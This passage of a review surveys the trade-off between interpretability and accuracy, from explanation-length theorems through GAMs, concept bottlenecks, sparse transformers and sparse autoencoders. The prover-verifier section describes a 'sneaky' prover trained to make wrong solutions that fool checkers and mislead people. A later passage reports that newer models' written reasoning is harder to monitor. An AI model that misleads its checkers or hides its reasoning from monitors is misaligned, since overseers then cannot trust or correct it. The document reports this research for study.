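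They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to every possible output. In simplified form, with all lengths in bits, their theorem is

expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the output given the input − small terms

The complexity on the right is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output. The small terms are a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length. The proof works by building such a program:

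1. Take a completely faithful explanation and use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output.
2. Give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. A standard method makes the code for the right output about as long as its log perplexity.
3. Put the explanation and the code together. Given the input, they are enough to reproduce the right output, so their total length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so.

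Suppose describing the right output takes at least 10,000 bits, even for someone who has the input. If the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation must be at least about 8,000 bits long.

A model in a complex environment therefore can't both perform well and have a short, completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang reason that developers usually can't change the environment and don't want a worse model, and that nobody can use an explanation too long to read. They conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. When a simpler model may replace the original, people give up performance instead.

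A model's code and parameters describe its behaviour exactly, so a completely faithful explanation always exists, but it can be very long. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with a billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format. Someone reading English day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits.

They also answer the objection that people can understand a long explanation if it is regular enough. They reply that a short program can generate such an explanation, and that program would itself be a short, completely faithful explanation, which the theorem rules out.

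### Yes/no answers, texts and images

The limit on how short an explanation can be depends on the output. The theorem sets no limit for a single loan decision or a yes/no diagnosis. A program that prints "yes" is a few characters long whatever the input, so the complexity of a one-bit answer is at most a small constant, and the inequality holds even for an empty explanation.

For longer outputs, the theorem still sets a limit, but often a modest one. A program can always contain the output and print it, so an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length. The theorem can therefore never require the explanation of a 300-word reply to be much longer than 300 words, and anyone who reads the reply could also read an explanation of that length. An image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about 6.3 million bits before compression, as much as 900,000 characters of plain text. The theorem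 could require a far longer explanation for such an image, though most images can be compressed a great deal.

"Completely faithful" also has a narrow meaning here, since such an explanation need not give a reason. If a system always gives the same reply to the same prompt, "this prompt produces this reply" is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that prompt. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also covers explanations of how the model works inside if researchers count the model's internal values as part of its output.

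The limit is stronger when one explanation must cover many cases. One can treat a million loan applications as a single input and the million correct decisions as a single output. If those decisions follow a short rule, their complexity given the applications is small and the explanation can be short. But if they follow an intricate pattern that the model has learned almost perfectly, a completely faithful explanation must be about as long as the shortest description of the pattern. Randomness in the outcomes doesn't lengthen the explanation, because it adds about as much to the log perplexity as to the complexity.

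So the theorem matters most where the right outputs are both complex and predictable. Suzuki and Wang give an extreme example where the right output is always the same long string with no pattern. A perfect model must contain the string in some form, and so must any completely faithful explanation of the model. Similarly, a completely faithful explanation of a system that has memorised many facts must contain those facts in some form.

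Nobody can calculate how complex the right outputs are for a task such as writing. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could do such tasks well, and their evidence, that text generation was poor until large language models arrived, is reasonable but indirect. The case against a short, complete explanation of a whole language model is strong, because the model can answer so many different questions. But for an explanation of one short reply, their inequality does not fully support their advice to give up complete faithfulness.

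### Why a short explanation may still be hard to understand

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. Sarkar gives the example of Newton's equations, which take up a few lines but have no general solution for three bodies that attract one another, so people have to approximate the paths numerically. A short program can likewise behave in ways nobody could predict by reading it.

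Something similar happens in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of patterns and rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern will stand for a single concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that requiring each pattern to do so can never make the description shorter or more accurate. Under simplifying assumptions, it also shows that the requirement makes the description worse whenever patterns in the best dictionary mix concepts.

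Some concepts often occur together, so using one pattern to stand for both saves space. In a small simulation with four concepts and three patterns, training reduced the error by turning patterns that each nearly matched a single concept into mixtures of concepts. Choosing explanations only for brevity and accuracy can therefore make them harder to read.

Understanding a model can also shorten a description of it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports proofs that very small language-model-style networks, trained to pick the largest of several numbers, reach at least a certain accuracy. The more the researchers understood about how a network worked, the shorter they could make the proof. The main obstacle was small errors that added up and, having no structure, could not be summarised. These errors resemble the exceptions in the classifier with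 arbitrary exceptions, though the networks were far simpler than any in practical use.

### What partial explanations can achieve

Suzuki and Wang leave open how long an explanation must be if it only has to be mostly faithful. Bressan and colleagues answer a related question for decision trees that imitate a yes/no classifier. They prove that some fixed depth of tree is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of the data exactly when trees of some fixed depth can beat guessing by a fixed margin for every distribution.

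The proof combines many weak trees by majority vote, then turns the vote into one large tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, and so on. The depths add up, so 100 trees of depth three become one tree with up to 300 questions on a path. If trees of depth three are wrong at most 40% of the time on any data, a related theorem guarantees a tree that is wrong 1% of the time. The theorem's limit on the depth of that tree is several hundred questions, though a particular classifier may need far fewer.

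The length of a complete explanation also depends on its format. One equation can describe a circle completely, but a decision tree that splits along straight lines can only approximate it. Kolmogorov complexity allows an explanation to be any program, so it gives the lowest possible limit on length. An explanation restricted to a decision tree may need to be much longer.

Rao proved that an explanation that only has to match the model near one case can, on average, be at least as accurate as an equally long explanation of the whole model. Popular methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP aim to give this kind of local explanation. They hide random parts of an input, record how the black-box model's output changes, and use those changes to estimate which features mattered.

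Explanation methods that query a model may fail to find a short local explanation even when one exists. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treated each query as a message that carries limited information. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, so identifying the right 5 takes about 26 bits. Identifying 5 out of 1,000 takes about 43 bits. If each query supplies at most a tenth of a bit, a method needs at least 260 queries for 100 features and 430 for 1,000.

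They proved that when the information needed per query exceeds what a query can supply, the chance of finding exactly the right features falls towards zero as the problem grows, however good the method is. In their simulations, the kinds of calculation that LIME and KernelSHAP use also failed in some cases where the queries supplied enough information. This may explain why dividing an image into finer pieces often makes such explanations worse. The analysis simplifies by treating any departure from a simple weighted sum as random noise.

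### Rules that demand an explanation

All these proofs are compatible with a rule that requires some explanation. People often give partial explanations. In Sarkar's example, an employee says they were late because their bus was cancelled, which answers the question without describing everything in the employee's mind. A partial explanation can also be entirely true. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model would have approved their loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Anyone with access to the model can check this, however complex the model is.

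If a rule demands a complete explanation of the whole model but sets no limit on length, a developer can comply by publishing the code and parameters, which hardly anyone could use. If people must also be able to read the explanation, only models with short descriptions can comply. The rule then requires the model itself to be interpretable, which reduces performance if no simple model does the task as well. Lipton's point that post hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy no longer applies, because the developer may have to change the model to make a complete explanation possible.

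Rao recommends that regulations specify what kind of explanation is acceptable and how much error it may contain, with stricter limits for riskier uses. For example, a regulator could require a one-page explanation that correctly predicts the model's decision in 99% of cases. The classifier with 1,000 exceptions would pass if its simple rule fit on the page, while the one with no pattern would fail.

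## Comparisons on tables of named variables

When a rule requires an interpretable model, developers need to know how much accuracy they will give up. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature that people chose and named. Credit files and many hospital records take this form.

### How the models make their predictions

In a generalized additive model (GAM), each feature's curve turns the feature's value into a risk score. The model adds these scores to a fixed baseline and converts the total into a probability:

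total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here β₀ is the baseline, the x's are the values of the *p* features, and the f's are the curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model of this kind in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other scores are all zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is about 30%.

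A scorecard is a GAM simplified for use by hand. Each curve becomes a few steps, and each step is worth a whole number of points. If a scorecard made from the pneumonia model used one point for every 0.2 on the risk scale, being 86 would be worth 2 points and the fever 5. The same patient would have 7 points, which a printed table would convert into a risk of 31%. Rounding changes this patient's estimated risk by only one percentage point.

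An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosting, a method that builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree in an EBM uses a single feature, so all the trees that use age add up to one curve for age. In ordinary boosted trees, such as those made by the popular program XGBoost, one tree may use several features, so the trees don't reduce to one curve per feature, and a model with a thousand of them is a black box. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on EBMs, describes their accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's.

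A plain GAM can't represent interactions between features, so EBMs usually add scores for a few pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues' program ranked all 1,035 pairs of their 46 features and kept ten. The scores for one pair show that cancer raises the risk of death most in the youngest patients.

An EBM with pairs cannot capture interactions among three or more features. Suppose there are three independent yes/no features, each "yes" half the time, and the outcome is "yes" when an odd number of them are. No single feature or pair carries any information about the outcome, so the EBM would do no better than chance, while a decision tree that split on all three features would always be right. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as losing performance on data dominated by complex interactions but staying competitive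 with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets.

People can follow a decision tree by hand, but *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) notes that deep trees take time to read. A program for optimised sparse trees therefore looks for the tree with the lowest training error plus a penalty for each leaf, or end point. If the penalty is one percentage point, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases. The program doesn't need to check every tree, because it calculates the best result that a partly built tree could lead to and drops that tree if it has already found a better result.

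### A scorecard with 27 characteristics

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, built a scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. He described it in a published reply to Breiman's 2001 claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Lenders had by then used scorecards for decades. Hoadley's had 162 weights and used 27 of the 36 available characteristics, and he called it the Fat Scorecard because a typical one used about 15. Models that used more of the characteristics did equally well on the test set, and adding adjustments for interactions did not improve the result.

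Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin argues that such cases are typical for tables with noisy outcomes. She cites two later studies of the company's data, both of which she worked on.

Nobody can consciously weigh 27 characteristics at once, let alone 36, so the Fat Scorecard fails Lipton's test of holding the whole model in mind. But a scorecard has no interactions, so a person can look up the points for one characteristic at a time and add them up by hand in a few minutes. A loan officer can also see which characteristics lost an applicant the most points.

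Hoadley's results partly support Weinberger. The Fat Scorecard did better than the thinner, traditional kind on the original test set and on data from one, two and three years later, so using more characteristics than people can keep in mind helped. The neural network's more complex rule brought no further gain.

### Interpretable methods compared with one another

Hoadley described one problem at one company. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Mattia Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Nine were for regression (predicting a number) and seven for classification (here, predicting yes or no), with four methods counted in both groups.

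The regression methods had a clear ranking. EBMs came first. Symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a GAM built from small neural networks, and a linear model with added squares and products of features formed the next group. Single decision trees and plain linear models were in the lowest group. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. Dataset properties such as the number of cases or features didn't reliably predict which method would win, so developers have to try several.

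The regression results suggest that stricter kinds of interpretability reduce accuracy. Adding squares and products made linear models more accurate but also much longer. Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but less well on larger ones. Learning theory predicts this pattern when a restriction stays fixed while the data grow. Giving symbolic regression more time didn't help, and Billa and colleagues think its selection rule penalised long formulas too heavily.

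The tree results only partly support Rudin's view that optimised trees remove much of the conflict Breiman saw. The optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but slightly less accurate and far slower to train. The slowest classification method was the GAM built from neural networks. Billa and colleagues allowed at most five minutes for each final training run, so these delays are tolerable for a model that a hospital trains once a year, but matter more to a company that retrains constantly.

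Billa and colleagues included no black-box models, so their study can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable one.

### Interpretable models against black boxes

Comparisons of interpretable models with black boxes have mostly found small differences. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. Whether the remaining 10% matters depends on the problem. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model cuts the error from 40% to 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement has an error of 13%, so it makes 30% more mistakes than the complex model.

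GAMs have improved since Hand's work. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the newer ones, and Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against a trade-off. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five kinds of GAM with six traditional machine learning models and found "no strict trade-off". This means that more interpretable models aren't always less accurate, but they could still be slightly less accurate on average.

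Black-box models have improved too. Boosted trees dominated tabular prediction for years, but they now compete with neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. The best known is TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It uses a table of past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new cases, without further training.

*TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models typically outperform boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points, with average accuracies of about 85–88% against 83–86%. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored an average of 0.854 on 49 classification data sets and XGBoost scored 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047, so the advantage is probably real but could be quite small.

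If EBMs roughly match boosted trees, a rule that allowed EBMs but not TabPFN would lower accuracy by about two to four points on typical benchmark tables. This estimate is rough because it combines comparisons made on different data. Still, it weakens Rudin's remark that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, since they have now made a small improvement.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some recognisable structure in TabPFN's internal activity, but also that how the model reaches its predictions is still poorly understood. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final step of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with visible weights. On 55 data sets, the altered models performed about as well as existing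 ones. A bank could see which past borrowers most influenced a decision, but a neural network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and that step is hard to follow.

People disagree about how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability partly because they use the word "interpretable" differently. *xRFM* (2025) applies it to a method that learns which features matter for judging similarity, then predicts from a case's similarity to past cases. The method had the best results on 100 regression tasks, but a person could not work through it as they could a scorecard.

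### Where the loss arose in kidney allocation

A study of kidney allocation shows which cases an interpretable model gets wrong, which an average over many data sets can't show. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. Staff offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they search for someone to accept it. They can place a kidney faster by going out of order, but then they pass over patients with higher priority.

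In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to identify which kidneys should be moved out of the normal order. It estimates the probability *p* that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and a penalty of 0.5 to moving an easy one out of it. The expected penalty is 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in order and 0.5*p* for moving it. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so kidneys with a lower *p* should be moved.

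Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, each estimate a range for *p*. Each model recommends an action only if its whole range is on one side of 2/3. The system follows a recommendation if both models make it, or if one makes it and the other abstains. If the models conflict or both abstain, the system defers the decision. In the study, XGBoost made the deferred decisions, though in practice a person could make them.

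On 21,574 test kidneys, the rules resolved 93.5% of the decisions. The system's average cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost alone (0.143 per kidney, compared with 0.131), and its accuracy was lower (80.2%, compared with 81.5%). These figures include XGBoost's decisions on the deferred kidneys, so they don't describe a fully interpretable system.

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rule set made a recommendation. The system's cost on these was 28% above XGBoost's when the tree decided alone and 20% above when the rule set did. These cases were most common among kidneys of middling quality, and XGBoost also did worse on them. On the 79.4% for which both models recommended the same action, the system's cost was only 4.8% higher. Deferring the single-model cases too would have reduced the overall increase to about 3%, but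 the tree and rule set would then have decided only four kidneys in five.

The test set included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had discarded. The system flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost flagged 2,079, or 159 more. Nobody knows how many of these a patient would have accepted.

The rules also let researchers question past practice. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of those concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than staff have assumed. The test counted the staff's past decisions as correct, so a system with better rules might have scored worse. The comparison with the literature was exploratory, and doctors would need to check the proposed changes.

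### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of people finding an error by reading a model comes from pneumonia research that began in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were at high risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

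Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which revealed the asthma problem that Lipton describes. Asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the features, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received more intensive care. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, accepting a real loss of accuracy, because they could not check the more accurate neural networks. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight.

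Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tested whether newer GAMs could avoid that loss. They used another data set from the original project, with 14,199 patients, and a much larger one for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
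| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM with pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on the other task. But the pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, so differences of less than 0.01 could be due to chance. The table also omits the neural networks from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues say that these networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, slightly more than the GAM's lead of 0.014. It is therefore uncertain whether the GAM matched the neural networks.

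The GAM had again learned that asthma lowers risk, and anyone looking at its graph for asthma could see this and remove or redraw the graph. The graphs also revealed problems that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate looked odd between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data turned out to contain no values in that range. Staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

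Removing the asthma score would probably lower the model's AUC on the test set, because the pattern holds there too. A repair that could save lives would therefore appear on a benchmark as a loss of accuracy. But reading the model helps only when the reader knows enough to recognise a mistake. The asthma score stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a misleading curve that looked medically plausible might have gone unnoticed.

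Large models are also harder to read. The hospital readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest listing the terms that matter most for each patient, usually fewer than 100. This explains individual predictions well, but an error like the asthma one could go unnoticed among thousands of terms that nobody had time to check.

### What benchmarks leave out

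People choose which data sets go into a benchmark. Billa and colleagues began with a public collection of 450 and excluded artificial data and problems with more than two categories, among others. Their reasons were sensible, but the remaining data sets aren't a random sample of the problems people face. An average can also hide differences between data sets. A mean gap of two points could come from a two-point gap on every table, or from a twenty-point gap on one in ten and no gap on the rest.

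People have also chosen the columns. A table has a column for blood pressure because someone thought it worth measuring, so much of the simplifying that Weinberger described happens before anyone trains a model. In Hoadley's simplified example of how Fair, Isaac did this, the engineers started with 24 numbers, a customer's bills and payments over the past 12 months. They derived up to thousands of characteristics from these, such as how often in the last six months the customer had been more than two months late, then narrowed them down to about 100. Much of the scorecard's power came from this work. A benchmark that starts from finished columns can't show how a scorecard would do without this work, or whether a black box could derive better characteristics from the raw records.

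Results also depend on how much effort researchers put into each method. The inventors of the GAM built from neural networks reported that it could outperform EBMs, but Billa and colleagues often found the reverse. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which didn't let EBMs use pairs of features.

Benchmarks rarely check whether people would understand the winning model correctly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) presents three GAMs trained on the same records of criminal reoffending. They were about equally accurate, but their curves showed very different patterns in the data, so someone who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The paper also found that GAMs using fewer features often did worse on less common outcomes, which an average over all cases can hide.

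Even a short model is hard to follow if people don't understand its features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one on phone customers and one on smoking. The researchers then took the ten most predictive features in each data set and kept the five that people understood best. Compared with using the five most predictive features, this changed accuracy (averaged over the two possible outcomes) by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Surprisingly, people rated "hearing (left)" worst in the smoking data, probably because nobody had told them what its values meant.

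## Comparisons on images, text and large language models

A credit file has named columns, so a lender can ask how many of them a model needs. An image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single number means much. If a bird moves ten pixels to the left, most of the numbers change even though the bird is the same. A GAM fitted to the pixels would have a readable curve for each of them, but it would be bad at recognising birds. It treats each pixel separately, and a bird is an arrangement of pixels. Text has a similar problem, because a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of the words after it.

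Neural networks get round this by learning their own features. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and uses the total to produce an output called its activation. Some neurons respond to things people recognise, such as the front of a car, but nobody chose or named these features.

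Limiting the number of input columns would therefore achieve nothing here. Developers who want a readable network must restrict something else, such as the information that passes through its middle layers, how densely its neurons connect or how it writes out its answers. Rudin's argument from noise hardly applies to images and text, so one would expect restrictions to hurt performance most in these fields.

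### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is a list of scores for named concepts, such as "yellow beak" or "striped wing", and y is the predicted species. The first step, g, is a neural network. The second, f, predicts the species from the scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. A birdwatcher can see which concepts led to the prediction, correct a wrong score and get a new prediction.

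In the original design, people had to label the concepts in every training image. *CBX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the explanations these models produce, describes later designs that avoid this labeling. Some add a layer of concepts to an already trained network. Others have a language model propose the concepts and use a model trained on both images and text to score them.

A bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. If two species differ only in tail length and no concept describes tails, no choice of f can tell them apart. With *k* yes/no concepts, a model can form at most 2^*k* different descriptions, so separating 200 species takes at least eight concepts, and in practice many more. Adding concepts lowers the approximation error but gives people more to read.

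*AnyBottle* (2026) measured this trade-off on six image data sets. Its method matched or exceeded the accuracy of a black-box "teacher" network, and needed far fewer concepts than earlier methods that also use no human labels. Tasks with finer distinctions, such as telling apart 102 kinds of flower, had to start with a larger set of concepts. Interpretability therefore sacrificed little or no accuracy relative to that teacher, but a stronger teacher would be harder to match, and the teacher was weak on one of the six data sets, a set of skin images.

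The choice of concepts seems to matter a good deal. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its concepts from a black-box network instead of having a person or a language model guess which ones will be useful. A program finds recurring patterns in the network's activity, and a language model that can process images names them and labels a sample of pictures. The resulting models were substantially more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks, which suggests that earlier designs lost some accuracy because they used the wrong concepts, not because of the bottleneck itself.

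These models are only partly interpretable, however. According to the same paper, the step that predicts the concepts remains a black box. A birdwatcher can see that "striped wing" counted towards a sparrow, but not what in the image produced the score for stripes.

The scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits, but ten scores with 100 distinguishable levels each can carry about 66. The model may learn to use the difference between 0.71 and 0.73 on "striped wing" to encode something about the tail. A leaky bottleneck can therefore be as accurate as a black box while its explanation leaves out part of the reason for the prediction. *AnyBottle* found its concepts at least as consistent as those of competing methods, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out leakage.

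*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) applies the bottleneck idea to language models, using a written summary to predict which questions a student will get right. One language model summarizes what the student knows, based on past answers, and a second model predicts new answers from the summary. In one example, a student had answered 30 questions and the second model had to predict the answers to four more. It got two of the four wrong with a summary of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and all four right with 256 or 512 tokens. A teacher would prefer to read the short summary, but it left out information needed for the predictions, which is the same tension as with the list of concepts. One student is not enough to estimate the average loss of accuracy.

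### Networks with most of their connections removed

A concept bottleneck makes a network readable at one point. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable in transformers, the kind of network used in large language models. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, each neuron connects to a great many others, so tracing its effect on an answer by hand is hopeless. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections by forcing their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, and in the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

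The models were small and trained only on Python code. To test how readable they were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One was to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and similar parts, with their connections) that could do the task while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. In sparse models these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

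The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later component finds the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. When the researchers froze this circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

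Gao and colleagues used a circuit for counting brackets as a stronger test of whether they had understood the model. The circuit determined whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. An average gets diluted as the text grows, so they predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability, whose inner workings nobody had analyzed.

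These more readable sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute (the amount of calculation) to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. On tables of named variables, interpretability lowered accuracy by at most a few points on average. With sparse models, a developer could in principle make up the difference with more compute, but one with a fixed budget would end up with a much weaker model. Gao and colleagues think there is considerable room for improvement, for example because many neurons stop working during training, but they doubt that networks of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

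Their results on scale are mixed:

- Removing more weights from a network of fixed size made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse.
- Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because the same number of connections could be spread over more neurons.
- Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.
- Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, they had trouble keeping the models interpretable at all.

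The second result means that the amount of ability a model loses for a given gain in readability isn't fixed. The last is the most serious for anyone who hopes to build a large interpretable language model, since even the small ones took a lot of work to read. Each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took one person about a day, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. The researchers also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

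Later work supports the claim that the sparse models themselves are readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could give separate explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models.

Gao and colleagues also tried keeping the dense model and using a sparse one to interpret it. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the value in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark instead of a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the punctuation that ends a line of code. This approach doesn't reduce the dense model's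 capabilities, but it makes the sparse model a post hoc explanation.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Training can also reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check, whatever goes on inside the network. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. Training a language model only to reach correct answers can make its written solutions harder to follow, so they brought in a second, smaller model as a checker. Their method repeats three steps:

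1. The small model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts anyway.

The verifier then trains again with the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Human participants who had limited time to check solutions also got better at judging the helpful prover's work as its training went on. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, so the same procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

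The prover's accuracy can rise during training even if the legibility requirement is holding it back. The loss is the difference in accuracy between this prover and one trained for the same amount on correctness alone. There is reason to expect a loss, because the helpful prover gets no credit for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. The loss should be larger on problems whose shortest correct solution is beyond the verifier, though a stronger verifier would reduce it.

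A legible solution also need not describe how the model arrived at its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which is right or wrong however it was found, but it matters a lot if people read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. Written reasoning is becoming less informative in the newest models, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

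### Translating a network's activity into readable features

Most interpretability research on large models looks for better ways to interpret the network without changing it. Interpreting individual neurons seemed unpromising for years because many appeared to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these mixed responses.

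At any one layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, *x*, usually a few thousand long. A sparse autoencoder rewrites *x* as a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

*z* = TopK(W₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = W₂*z* + *b*

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt list *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each entry in *z* is a learned feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the passages that activate it.

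The rebuilt list is never perfect, and the error *e* = *x* − *x̂* is the part of the network's activity that the features miss. Some of *e* might be irrelevant to the model's answers. To find out, researchers replace *x* with *x̂*, let the model continue and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that this replacement removes *e*. If predictions stayed just as good, the features would contain everything the model needs at that layer, but if predictions get worse, the model was relying on something that no feature captures.

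The gap is an imperfect measure. Some of the damage may arise because *x̂* is an unusual list of numbers that the rest of the network never received in training. Even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that people can understand the features. Researchers testing one feature often add *e* back, which keeps performance intact but also returns the unexplained part to the model.

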